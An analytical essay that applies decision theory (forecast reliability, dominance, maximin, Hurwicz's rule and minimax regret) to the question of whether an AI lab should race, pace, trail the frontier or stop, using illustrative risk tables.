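Waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens provides almost no check on forecasts of its probability. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance this century at 1 percent and another at 10 percent. If the century passed without a catastrophe, that would favour the first forecast by only 1.1 to 1 (0.99 to 0.90). A catastrophe would favour the second by 10 to 1, but there might be nobody left to compare the forecasts.

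### Why a single figure may lack a foundation

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against relying on such figures. They argue that a forecaster could base a probability on past cases, on a theory of what causes the event, or on personal judgement. For asteroid strikes, scientists have a record of earlier impacts and a good physical theory. For AI catastrophe, they think forecasters have only personal judgement, and that expressing it as a number makes it seem more precise than it is.

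It is hard to choose which past cases count. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives two possibilities in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, which suggests a risk near zero. But about a dozen times in human evolution, he says, a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. Both comparisons are loose, and the statistics cannot show which one fits AI better. Some writers call trading such examples "reference class tennis".

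Estimates from models are no more stable. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong in succession. If each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total risk is 33 percent. At 60 percent each it is 8 percent, and at 40 percent it is 1 percent. If instead there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10 percent chance, the total is 41 percent. These figures are illustrative, but reasonable people disagree by at least this much about the steps and about how they combine. The inputs also change quickly. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in the first round to 2047 in the 2023 round.

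Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on probability estimates that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible. This is a sound objection to treating 5 percent or 20 percent as a measurement, but estimates that are too unreliable to justify restricting a lab are also too unreliable to show that the lab's "calculated bet" is a good one.

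### When the odds depend on the lab

Amodei objects to describing the risk as "grim cosmic dice". Dice have the same odds whoever throws them, but he argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. If he is right, asking for *the* probability of catastrophe is an incomplete question until it specifies what developers do, and better data would not fix that.

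Amodei has also put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The two positions are compatible because a forecaster can average over the choices people might make. Suppose the risk is 5 percent if developers are careful and 45 percent if they are careless, with a one-in-four chance that they are careless. The average risk is 15 percent, but someone deciding how careful to be needs the two separate figures.

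A lab deciding whether to stay at the frontier likewise needs separate odds for staying and leaving. In some futures there is no catastrophe whatever the lab does. The others fall into three groups:

- With probability *d*, a catastrophe happens whether the lab stays or leaves.
- With probability *b*, a catastrophe happens only if the lab leaves.
- With probability *h*, a catastrophe happens only if the lab stays.

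The total risk is *d* + *h* if the lab stays and *d* + *b* if it leaves, where *d* is the risk common to both cases, so staying is safer when *b* is greater than *h*. For illustration, if *d* is 15 percent, *h* is 2 percent and *b* is 3 percent, the total risk is 17 percent if the lab stays and 18 percent if it leaves. Changing *d* to 1 percent or 60 percent would not change the choice.

This limits what even an excellent survey of overall risk could contribute. While the lab is at the frontier and expected to remain there, experts who estimate the risk correctly will report *d* + *h* and leave out *b*, because it covers the futures in which the lab's presence prevents the catastrophe. A figure of 17 percent is therefore consistent with both a very helpful lab and a very harmful one.

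LEAP and the Delphi study come closer because they attach conditions to their questions. The Delphi experts thought that practical mitigations would reduce the number of risks with more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm from 18 to five. LEAP's median expert put the risk by 2100 five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Some of that difference may come from weaker regulation or fiercer competition in worlds with rapid progress, so speeding up AI would not necessarily multiply the risk by five. Neither panel estimated the effect of one lab's departure.

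The odds also depend on how other people react. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A widely believed forecast of 30 percent might also prompt such rules, which would push the true risk below 30 percent.

Amodei's view is that careful development can make the risk very small. This is a claim about the probability of catastrophe under one set of choices, and it needs evidence as much as a pessimist's claim does.

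### The case for giving a number anyway

Leonard Savage gave the classic theoretical argument for probabilities in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started from rules for consistent choice, including that a person can rank any two options. Another rule, the sure-thing principle, is that the ranking should not depend on states in which both options lead to the same outcome. Savage proved that anyone who follows all his rules chooses as if they assigned a single probability to each event and maximised expected value, measured on their own scale of how good outcomes are. The proof requires no record of similar cases.

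Bets can reveal the probability a person assigns to an event. Suppose someone can choose between a prize if a dam fails this year and the same prize if a wheel with 100 equal sectors stops on a marked one. If they have no preference when three sectors are marked, their probability of a dam failure is 3 percent. Ordinary decisions can reveal limits on a probability. A city that pays $1 million for a barrier whose only benefit is to prevent a $50 million flood loss acts as if the chance of that flood were at least 2 percent, even if the mayor insists that nobody can know the chance.

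On this view, people who refuse to give a number are hiding the one they are using. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Someone who meant 2 percent and someone who meant 40 percent could both use that phrase, though they might want very different precautions. The Anthropic researcher in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gave critics a more definite claim to dispute by putting a number on the risk over the next ten years.

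People can sometimes choose a policy without settling on a probability of catastrophe. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone might support a slowdown at a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, or only at 20 percent if they expect the slowdown itself to do great harm. The researchers' support shows only that each puts the risk above some personal threshold.

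Two people can satisfy all of Savage's axioms even if one puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and the other at 90 percent. Such consistency may be enough for a private decision, but a lab that imposes a risk on everyone needs reasons that other people can accept.

The rules themselves are open to challenge. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes critics who doubt that real-world uncertainty can always be neatly expressed as probabilities, and the economist Daniel Ellsberg devised an experiment in which many sensible people break the sure-thing principle. Savage intended the theory for "small worlds", in which the chooser can list the relevant states and outcomes in advance. The choice must also have no influence on which state occurs. Catastrophe fails this condition if Amodei is right, but the futures behind *d*, *b* and *h* meet it because they already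 specify what would happen under each option.

### Why ignorance is not safety

A judge who rejects all the numbers can still have reason to worry. Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the inference that because nobody has any idea how things will go, they will be fine. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that no one can predict the long-term results of a radically new technology and that society should go ahead with it. Alexander's counterexample is a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. The lack of a well-founded probability that it was hostile would be no reason for calm.

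Alexander is right about the inference, but his rule of assigning a probability of 50 percent under complete ignorance is less convincing. A person who knows nothing could divide the future into catastrophe and no catastrophe and give each 50 percent, but could also divide it into extinction, permanent loss of control and neither, and equal weight would then give catastrophe two-thirds. Alexander makes a similar objection to people who list a hundred possible outcomes and assign 1 percent to each. He does not claim complete ignorance about AI, and he puts the chance of extinction at 33 percent after considering the arguments.

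Both sides of the debate about build-to-steer can draw unjustified conclusions from not knowing the risk. A lab cannot proceed as if the risk were small because nobody knows it, nor can a critic conclude from that alone that the lab should close, since the risk after it closes is also unknown. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this fallacy because they conclude only that existing estimates are a poor basis for policy, not that AI is safe.

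### Estimates from imagined disasters

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to base probability estimates on more evidence. They think AI presents a worse problem than Knight's, because people cannot even list all the disasters whose probabilities they want to estimate. They model their approach on an exercise from America's terrorism insurance programme, in which insurers estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta. The insurers are given the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

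The proposed process for AI has three repeating steps:

1. A team writes a detailed scenario in which AI causes a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimates how likely the scenario is and how much damage it would do.
3. An agency combines these estimates with those for disasters that have already happened, publishes the result and commissions another scenario.

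The expected annual loss from each kind of disaster is its yearly frequency, λ, multiplied by its average cost, ξ. If underwriters expect AI to cause a power grid failure once in 200 years, at a cost of $40 billion, the expected loss is $200 million a year. An analyst who studies only past events might still notice some risks that people have imagined but that haven't happened. If π is the share noticed, the error in the analyst's estimate of the loss is (π − 1)λξ. If π is 30 percent, the analyst counts $60 million a year and misses $140 million.

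Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently, and they expect the process to curb both exaggerated fears and complacency. They also want scenarios to show which human or machine actions could have prevented the disaster. This would help with the problem Amodei raises, because underwriters could assess each scenario with and without a safety-focused lab at the frontier. The difference would be an estimate of that lab's effect.

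Much ambiguity would remain. The estimate would still omit disasters that nobody has imagined, however many rounds the agency runs, and a long list of scenarios could make analysts overconfident that they had covered everything. The model also assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If all the underwriters shared the same mistaken view of AI, their errors would not cancel, and they would have no insurance claims to learn from. Analysts would also have to decide how many similar attacks one detailed story about the New York subway represents, without counting overlapping stories twice.

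The process is therefore more likely to produce a better-supported range than a single reliable figure. A range is already a reasonable answer for the overall risk, since the sceptics' estimates are low but not zero and the case for near-certainty has persuaded few experts. There is much less evidence on *b* and *h*, because none of these surveys asked what would happen if a particular lab left. A judge who can defend limits for both can compare staying and leaving across the whole range, but otherwise will have to use tests that rely only on the possible outcomes.

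## Drawing up the decision table and looking at worst cases

The tests that rely only on possible outcomes all start from a decision table, which has a row for each option, a column for each state and an entry for how well the option does in that state. Decision theory gives little help in drawing one up because, as Dominitz and Manski explain, it takes the options, the states and the scale as given. The chooser has to supply them, and even a sound rule will give a bad answer if the table is badly drawn.

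### Options, states and a scale

The options should be things that one lab can do by its own decision. Four of them cover most of the debate:

- At full pace, the lab trains and releases stronger models as fast as it can and tries to lead the field.
- With a paced frontier, it stays among the leaders but deliberately slows the growth of its models' capabilities and presses its rivals to do the same.
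- Behind the frontier, it does safety research on models that trail the best by some months and gives up most of its commercial ambitions.
- If it stops and campaigns, it ends model development, says publicly that the technology is too dangerous, and spends its remaining money and reputation on winning a coordinated halt.

The states in the table can start from the three scenarios in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, which differ in how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenario, methods that existed in 2023 are largely sufficient, and safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, the problem is "essentially unsolvable", and nobody should build very advanced AI.

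Anthropic gave itself a different job in each scenario. In the optimistic one, its choices would matter much less. In the intermediate one, it would find and spread safe ways to train powerful models. In the pessimistic one, it would gather evidence that safety methods cannot work and raise the alarm. The intermediate job depends on how other developers react, so that scenario has to be split into a *steerable* state, where they mostly copy a leading lab's precautions, and a *racing* state, where they mostly respond to its presence by speeding up. The optimistic and pessimistic scenarios become the *easy* and *hard* states.

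Each entry is an estimate of the percentage chance that an option would avoid catastrophe if a particular state were the true one. People can therefore use the table without knowing how likely each state is. The American legal scholar Farber (2012) treats conflicting scientific models the same way in *Uncertainty*. One model might give an expected harm of $1 billion and another $10 billion, with no way to tell which is right. If the entries recorded only whether a catastrophe happened, worst-case rules would be useless here, because every option could end in one.

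All the entries below are illustrative.

| Option | Easy | Steerable | Racing | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pace | 98 | 80 | 40 | 5 |
| Paced frontier | 96 | 75 | 55 | 10 |
| Behind the frontier | 94 | 50 | 60 | 12 |
| Stop and campaign | 90 | 40 | 65 | 20 |

The entries in the easy state fall short of 100 because a careless developer might not use safety methods that work. A careful lab at the frontier makes that a little less likely. The lab's position matters most in the steerable state, where the chance of avoiding catastrophe halves if the lab stops. The order of the options reverses in the racing state because a fast lab makes everyone else faster. In the hard state every option is bad, and stopping is the least bad because it sends the strongest warning and adds nothing to the race.

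The best option in every column is either full pace or stopping. That does not rule out the paced frontier, because the lab has to choose without knowing which column it is in.

### Common errors

The simplest mistake is to omit options. Dominitz and Manski mention research on "consideration sets", the limited sets of options that people actually consider. People who argue over whether a lab should race or shut down leave out the two middle rows, and a lab that considers only racing and shutting down may pick one that it would have rejected if it had considered all four options.

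Another easy mistake is to choose states that depend on the act. Suppose the columns were "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". In either column, the lab earns more money by staying, so staying appears better whatever happens. By the same reasoning, a student should never revise for an exam, since revision is wasted effort whether they are going to pass or fail. In both cases, the choice affects which state comes about. "Rivals race" would be a faulty state for the same reason, because the lab's own speed may make them race. The racing state in the table describes how rivals are disposed to react, which the lab's choice of row does not change.

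This table also leaves out lost benefits, because its scale counts only catastrophe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. He makes the point about new technologies generally in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). Someone judging the strategy can account for these benefits by deciding how much extra risk they are worth. If losing one lab's products were as bad as a 3-percentage-point increase in the risk of catastrophe, the entries for stopping would fall to 87, 37, 62 and 17.

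That deduction should cover only what the one lab would have contributed, since its competitors would go on supplying similar products. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lists much larger losses for a nation that halts frontier AI by mistake. The nation could forgo economic, military, scientific and medical benefits and fall behind nations that continue. The deduction for a single company should not include all of these losses.

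The same paper helps to identify options that only governments have. Barrett and colleagues examine the treaty against superintelligence proposed in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they say that the heads of several governments would have to decide on it together. A lab can only campaign for such a treaty. Suppose that, in the hard state, an enforced halt would give an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, a failed campaign would leave a 5 percent chance, and the campaign has a one in five chance of success. The entry for stopping is then 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 5, or 20, as in the table. Entering 80 would assume that the lab could impose the halt itself.

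### Dominance

One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski report that almost all researchers agree on discarding dominated options. For example, closing quietly and giving no warning might score 90, 40, 62 and 8. Stopping and campaigning would dominate that option, so the lab could discard closing quietly.

None of the four options in the table dominates another. Outcomes get worse in the easy and steerable states and better in the racing and hard ones as the rows go from full pace to stopping.

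Given this pattern, a person who left out half the states would find the choice simple. Full pace would dominate every other option if only the easy and steerable states were possible, and stopping would if only the racing and hard states were. Dominitz and Manski warn that too small a set of states makes good options look dominated, while too large a set keeps bad options from being ruled out. Two people could agree on every number in the table and still each think the other's choice plainly foolish, because one is certain that rivals will follow a careful lab and the other is certain that they will race it.

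### Maximin

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in a 1950 book, ranks each option only by the lowest entry in its row. The lowest entries are 5 for full pace, 10 for the paced frontier, 12 for staying behind and 20 for stopping, so stopping ranks first.

Maximin requires little information. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that the chooser only has to rank the outcomes from worst to best, not say how much worse one is than another. A judge could doubt every number in the table and still use maximin, as long as the outcomes in the hard column stayed in the same order.

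But that order is disputable. The 20 for stopping assumes a one in five chance that the campaign succeeds. If the chance is *s*, the entry is 5 + 75*s*, which exceeds the 12 for staying behind only when *s* is above about 9 percent. So although maximin needs no probabilities for the states, its answer here depends on the probability that a campaign will work. The readers who thought the public would see a shutdown as a losing company's excuse would put that probability very low.

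A defender of the build-to-steer strategy could also dispute who is best placed to raise the alarm. If Anthropic is right that only work on large models is likely to show that they are dangerous, a paced lab with fresh evidence might persuade governments more easily than a closed lab with old evidence. Swapping the 10 and the 20 in the hard column to reflect this makes the paced frontier the maximin choice.

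Anthropic leans somewhat towards worst-case thinking. It said that people should always act as though they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have enough evidence that they are not, because the most pessimistic scenarios could look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. This is weaker than maximin because it requires a lab to keep the hard state in the table, but not to base its whole decision on that state.

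### If rivals finish anyway

If the replacement claim is true in its strongest form, other developers build the fatal system in the hard state whatever this lab does. Every entry in the hard column is then 5, so maximin ranks the options equally.

A natural way to break the tie is to compare the next-worst outcomes. According to Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), the philosopher John Rawls favoured a similar method for comparing societies. It compares the worst-off person in each society, then the second worst-off if those are tied, and so on.

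| Option | Worst outcome | Next-worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Full pace | 5 (hard) | 40 (racing) |
| Paced frontier | 5 (hard) | 55 (racing) |
| Behind the frontier | 5 (hard) | 50 (steerable) |
| Stop and campaign | 5 (hard) | 40 (steerable) |

The paced frontier comes out best in this comparison because it does tolerably well whether rivals follow or race. Full pace does badly if rivals race, and stopping does badly if they would have followed.

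The result depends heavily on whether the table includes the middle options. If the only options are full pace and stopping, the two tie at 5 and again at 40, and full pace wins the third comparison by 80 to 65. A lab that left pacing out of the table would therefore conclude that it should go as fast as possible.

The result also depends on the tie being exact. If stopping raised the chance in the hard state from 5 to 6 percent and the other options did not, maximin would pick stopping again, even though the paced frontier does 35 points better in the steerable state.

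### Weighing the best case against the worst

Maximin gives the best case no weight. As a compromise, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed taking a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes. He also worked on describing all the rules that depend only on those two outcomes, and published a first version in 1951 and a tidier one later with Kenneth Arrow, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020).

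If *w* is the weight on the best case, an option's score is

*w* × best + (1 − *w*) × worst

For full pace this is 98*w* + 5(1 − *w*), or 5 + 93*w*. The other scores are 10 + 86*w* for the paced frontier, 12 + 82*w* for staying behind and 20 + 70*w* for stopping.

| Weight on the best case | Full pace | Paced frontier | Behind the frontier | Stop and campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
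| 0.5 | 51.5 | 53 | 53 | 55 |
| 0.68 | 68.2 | 68.5 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| 0.8 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 77.6 | 76 |

Stopping wins when the weight is below 0.625, the paced frontier wins from there up to about 0.714, and full pace wins above that. Staying behind the frontier never wins. At a weight of 0.68, all four scores are within a point of one another, so the rule favors the paced frontier only slightly.

The weight measures how hopeful the chooser is willing to be. It is not the probability of the easy state, and no evidence about AI can show that 0.6 is right and 0.7 wrong. Farber, who proposes a precautionary principle of the same form, regards this as an advantage because officials have to say which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider and how optimistic to be about them, and the public can see the judgement they made.

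Farber applies the rule to climate change with a best case in which warming brings a benefit of $1 trillion and a worst case in which it destroys $1,000 trillion. Even if the best case gets 99 times as much weight as the worst, the weighted average is a loss of about $9 trillion, so a large investment in prevention is worthwhile for almost anyone. For nanotechnology, which could bring great benefits as well as serious harm, Farber thinks the rule supports caution but probably not a halt to research.

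AI could have benefits like those of nanotechnology and a worst case at least as bad as that of climate change. But Farber's climate argument depends on the assumption that prevention would avoid the worst case. In the lab's table, stopping only lowers the chance of catastrophe in the hard state from 95 percent at full pace to 80 percent, so an optimistic chooser may reasonably prefer another option.

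The main weakness of Hurwicz's rule for this dispute is that it leaves out the middle columns. Every row has its best outcome in the easy state and its worst in the hard state, so the steerable and racing states have no effect on the scores, although most of the disagreement about build-to-steer is about them. Cutting the paced frontier's 75 and 55 in those two states to 10 each would leave its score unchanged.

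If rivals finish anyway and every hard entry is 5, the rule picks full pace at any weight above zero, because full pace scores 98 in the easy state and the paced frontier scores 96. The next-worst comparison picks the paced frontier from the same table.

### The argument for precaution

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example in which worst-case reasoning is attractive. Under option A, a person will either receive $100 or be shot. Under option B, they will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If they have no idea how likely each result is, B seems the sensible choice, because the extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot.

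Gardiner adapts conditions from Rawls to say when maximin is reasonable. Sunstein and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy both describe them:

1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The chooser cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so a far-fetched threat does not count.

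Gardiner offers this as a core version of the *precautionary principle*, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before science has established that it will happen. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments endorsed a mild version, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Applied to AI, the mild version means that ignorance does not justify complacency, but it is not enough to decide between the four rows.

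Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require regulation wherever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that such a rule is paralysing, "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between", because every course carries some risk. Catastrophe is possible in every row of the lab's table, so the strong principle would forbid all four options.

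Defenders of precaution reply that most versions apply only to severe harms, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. The first reply doesn't help here, because the harm is catastrophic under every option. The second is better, but it requires comparing how dangerous the options are. Maximin makes that comparison, so it can recommend an option where the strong principle cannot.

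### Objections to maximin

The economist John Harsanyi thought that maximin gave absurd advice in ordinary life. Suppose someone living in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but to take the Chicago job they must fly there the next day. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires them to take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much they want the Chicago job. By the same rule, nobody could cross a street. Harsanyi concluded that it is irrational to let a very unlikely event determine a choice.

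This example depends on knowing that plane crashes are rare. Sunstein replies that maximin is meant for situations where nobody can assign such probabilities, so it does not imply an unlimited fear of risk. He accepts that the objection can succeed when people know at least that the probability is within some low range. Nobody has shown that the hard state is as unlikely as a plane crash, so a lab cannot dismiss it the way Harsanyi's traveller can dismiss a crash.

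Harsanyi's underlying complaint still applies to the table. Suppose, for simplicity, that only the steerable and hard states are possible. Stopping is 10 points better than the paced frontier in the hard state and 35 points worse in the steerable state, so it has the higher expected value only if the hard state is more than about 78 percent likely. Under maximin, stopping is the better choice even if the hard state is 1 percent likely. A judge who has some confidence that the hard state is not nearly certain can find that troubling without a precise probability.

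Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is under one option than another, and what the chooser gives up to avoid it. He compares an option with outcomes of 10 and −5 to one with outcomes of 15 and −6. Maximin picks the first, which makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is trivial and the difference between 10 and 15 is large. For the lab, the 10-point difference in the hard state and the 35-point difference in the steerable state are both matters of life and death, so this comparison does not favour stopping as clearly as maximin does.

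Leonard Savage's objection was that maximin is too pessimistic, and he proposed comparing options by regret instead.

### Whether Gardiner's conditions hold

The first condition largely holds, because nobody has well-founded probabilities for the four states, and estimates of how rivals would respond are especially poor.

The fourth condition probably holds too. Anthropic treats the hard state as a serious possibility, even though it has commercial reasons to play it down. But the condition also applies to dangers that stopping might create. One of Dickens's readers, for example, expected the government to seize the closed lab's models. Suppose a judge adds a state in which this happens, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe in it is 50 percent at full pace, 45 percent with a paced frontier, 30 percent behind the frontier and 3 percent if the lab stops. Under maximin, the best choice is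 then to stay behind the frontier, where the worst chance is still 12 percent, rather than to stop. Anyone who relies on maximin therefore has to explain why they count only some frightening states as realistic.

The third condition is only half met. The rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, as Gardiner requires, but so does stopping. The encyclopedia notes that the guaranteed minimum must be acceptable, and stopping guarantees only a 20 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is not acceptable by any ordinary standard. Even outside the hard state, stopping leaves a 35 percent chance of catastrophe if rivals are disposed to race and a 60 percent chance if they would have followed. In Gardiner's example, option B removes any chance of being shot, but none of the lab's options removes the chance of catastrophe.

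The second condition clearly fails. It applies when gains above the minimum are unimportant, like the extra $50. On the lab's scale, those gains are further chances of avoiding catastrophe, which matter most to the people most worried about AI. Someone who would make great sacrifices to raise the chance from 10 to 20 percent in the hard state can't be indifferent to raising it from 40 to 75 percent in the steerable one.

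Gardiner's conditions fit a halt enforced by governments better than they fit one lab stopping alone. A government halt would have an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe even in the hard state, so its guaranteed minimum would be much closer to acceptable, and the other options would look far worse. The second condition would still be in dispute, because people would lose AI's benefits or wait longer for them, and Sunstein thinks those benefits could be very large. But Barrett and colleagues note that nations could later withdraw from a treaty and resume development, so at least some of the benefits would be delayed instead of lost. Precaution is therefore a better argument for governments to agree on a halt than for one lab to stop alone. It supports stopping alone mainly to the extent that doing so makes such an agreement more likely.

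## Comparing options by regret

Savage made his proposal in 1951, in a review of Wald's book, as Dominitz and Manski recount. An option's *regret* in a given state is how far it falls short of the best option for that state. If *v*(*a*, *s*) is the table's entry for option *a* in state *s*, then

regret(*a*, *s*) = highest entry in column *s* − *v*(*a*, *s*)

Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. On the lab's scale, an option's regret is how many percentage points higher the chance of avoiding catastrophe would have been under the best option.

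In the racing state, for example, stopping gives the best chance, 65 percent. Full pace gives 40 percent, so its regret there is 25 percentage points. The same subtraction for every entry gives the following table. Its numbers are illustrative, like those in the table they come from.

| Option | Easy | Steerable | Racing | Hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pace | 0 | 0 | 25 | 15 | 25 |
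| Paced frontier | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Behind the frontier | 4 | 30 | 5 | 8 | 30 |
| Stop and campaign | 8 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The paced frontier ranks first because it is within 10 points of the best option in every state, although it is never the best itself. Stopping, the maximin choice, ranks last.

### Why the two rules disagree

Every option has its worst outcome in the hard state, so maximin depends only on that column, where the best option scores 15 points more than the worst. Minimax regret also depends on the 40 points the lab gives up by stopping if its rivals would have followed it.

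Suppose somebody outside the lab invents a safeguard that raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the hard state by 60 points, whatever the lab does. The hard column becomes 65, 70, 72 and 80. The differences between the lab's options stay the same, so the regrets do too, and the paced frontier still ranks first. Maximin's choice, however, changes from stopping to the paced frontier, whose worst outcome is now 55. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) defines "bonus invariance" as the principle that adding a constant to a whole column should not change the choice. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule both violate it.

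Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, criticise worst-case rules, much as Sunstein does, for letting a tiny improvement in one terrible scenario outweigh large improvements in others. They also compared the worst-case rule with minimax regret on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs from 0 to 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329, about 4 percent lower, under minimax regret.

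### Manski's case for the rule

The economist Charles Manski has argued for minimax regret in a series of papers. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, describes an option's largest regret as its greatest distance from the best choice, and therefore as a measure of how much harm the chooser's ignorance can do. In the lab's table, if a lab paces, no other listed option would have improved the chance by more than 10 points, whichever state is true. The chance itself can still be low, as in the hard state, where it is only 10 percent.

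Manski's practical argument for minimax regret over maximin is that it makes better use of evidence. If a doctor has to choose between two treatments after a randomised trial, applying minimax regret usually comes close to choosing the treatment that did better, while applying maximin means ignoring the results. Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" partly for this reason.

The same difference appears in the lab's table. Suppose an investigation found that rival companies would never copy a leading lab, ruling out the steerable state. The four options' largest regrets would then be 25, 10, 8 and 8, so minimizing the largest regret would favor falling behind or stopping. If the investigation ruled out the racing state instead, the largest regrets would be 15, 10, 30 and 40, which would favor pacing. Maximin recommends stopping in both cases because neither finding rules out the hard state.

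The rule also lets a chooser consider several theories without picking one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes a study that applied it to climate policy. Climate scientists have several dozen models and no agreed way to identify the best one. The usual practice is to combine them into a single forecast, but Manski and two colleagues treated each credible model as possibly correct and looked for the policy that kept the largest regret across the models as small as possible.

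Minimax regret can also favour a mixture. Suppose treatment A cures between 40 and 70 percent of patients and treatment B cures between 30 and 90 percent. A planner using maximin would give everyone A. Under minimax regret, B is the better single treatment, because A could fall short of B by up to 50 percentage points, while B could fall short of A by at most 40. But a planner who can divide the patients should give B to five-ninths of them and A to the rest, which cuts the largest regret to about 22 points. People who fund both safety work inside AI companies and campaigns against those companies might find this attractive. But the calculation relies on some patients recovering even if others do not, and a catastrophe would affect everyone, so the benefit of dividing patients does not carry over directly.

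### How much influence pacing can lose

The paced frontier's entry of 75 in the steerable state depends on a slower lab keeping nearly all its influence. But a lab that slowed down could lose customers, recruits and its place in discussions with governments. If the entry fell to 50, pacing's largest regret would be 30, and full pace would rank first because its largest regret is 25.

The two options tie when pacing's entry for the steerable state is 55. Full pace scores 40 points more than stopping in that state, so pacing has to preserve more than 15 of those points, or three-eighths of the benefit of being at the frontier. A slower lab could probably preserve that much if Mowshowitz is right about influence, but no measurements confirm it.

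If pacing fails this test, going faster becomes the minimax regret choice, which may surprise people who think of minimax regret as a cautious rule. This result is also sensitive to the estimates. If full pace left a 30 percent chance in the racing state instead of 40, full pace's largest regret would be 35, and the paced frontier and staying behind would tie for first at 30.

### An option that nobody chooses

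Suppose the lab could also dissolve itself and give all its money to an independent campaign for a halt. Unlike stopping, this would leave no company to advise governments or share its methods. The chances of avoiding catastrophe are 88, 30, 55 and 45 percent. On the earlier assumptions about campaigns, 45 percent in the hard state implies that the campaign succeeds slightly more than half the time, which is optimistic.

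| Option | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|
| Full pace | 25 | 40 |
| Paced frontier | 10 | 35 |
| Behind the frontier | 30 | 33 |
| Stop and campaign | 40 | 40 |
| Dissolve and fund a campaign | not listed | 50 |

Dissolving ranks last, but adding it to the options changes the choice from the paced frontier to staying behind. It raises the best score in the hard state from 20 to 45, so every other option now has a large regret there. Staying behind scores 2 points more than pacing in that state, and under minimax regret this outweighs the 25 points by which it scores less in the steerable state. Minimax regret now has the fault that Anderson and Zachary criticise in worst-case rules.

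Staying behind, the new choice, is hard to defend in other ways. In pairwise comparisons, it would lose to full pace, the paced frontier and dissolving. Among the original four options, it has the highest expected value only if the steerable state is less than about 6 percent likely.

The choice is also very sensitive to the new option's entry in the hard state:

| Chance in the hard state if the lab dissolves | Minimax regret choice |
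|---|---|
| Below 40% | Paced frontier |
| 40 to 52% | Behind the frontier |
| 52 to 70% | Stop and campaign |
| Above 70% | Dissolve and fund a campaign |

Someone who thought the campaign had a 40 percent chance of success would have the lab pace, while someone who thought it had a 70 percent chance would have it stop. Both would reject dissolving.

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that minimax regret can let an undesirable option influence the choice among the others, which violates a principle known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Manski replies that violating the principle is a fault only if it leaves the chooser worse off. When minimax regret picks a single option, no other option dominates it.

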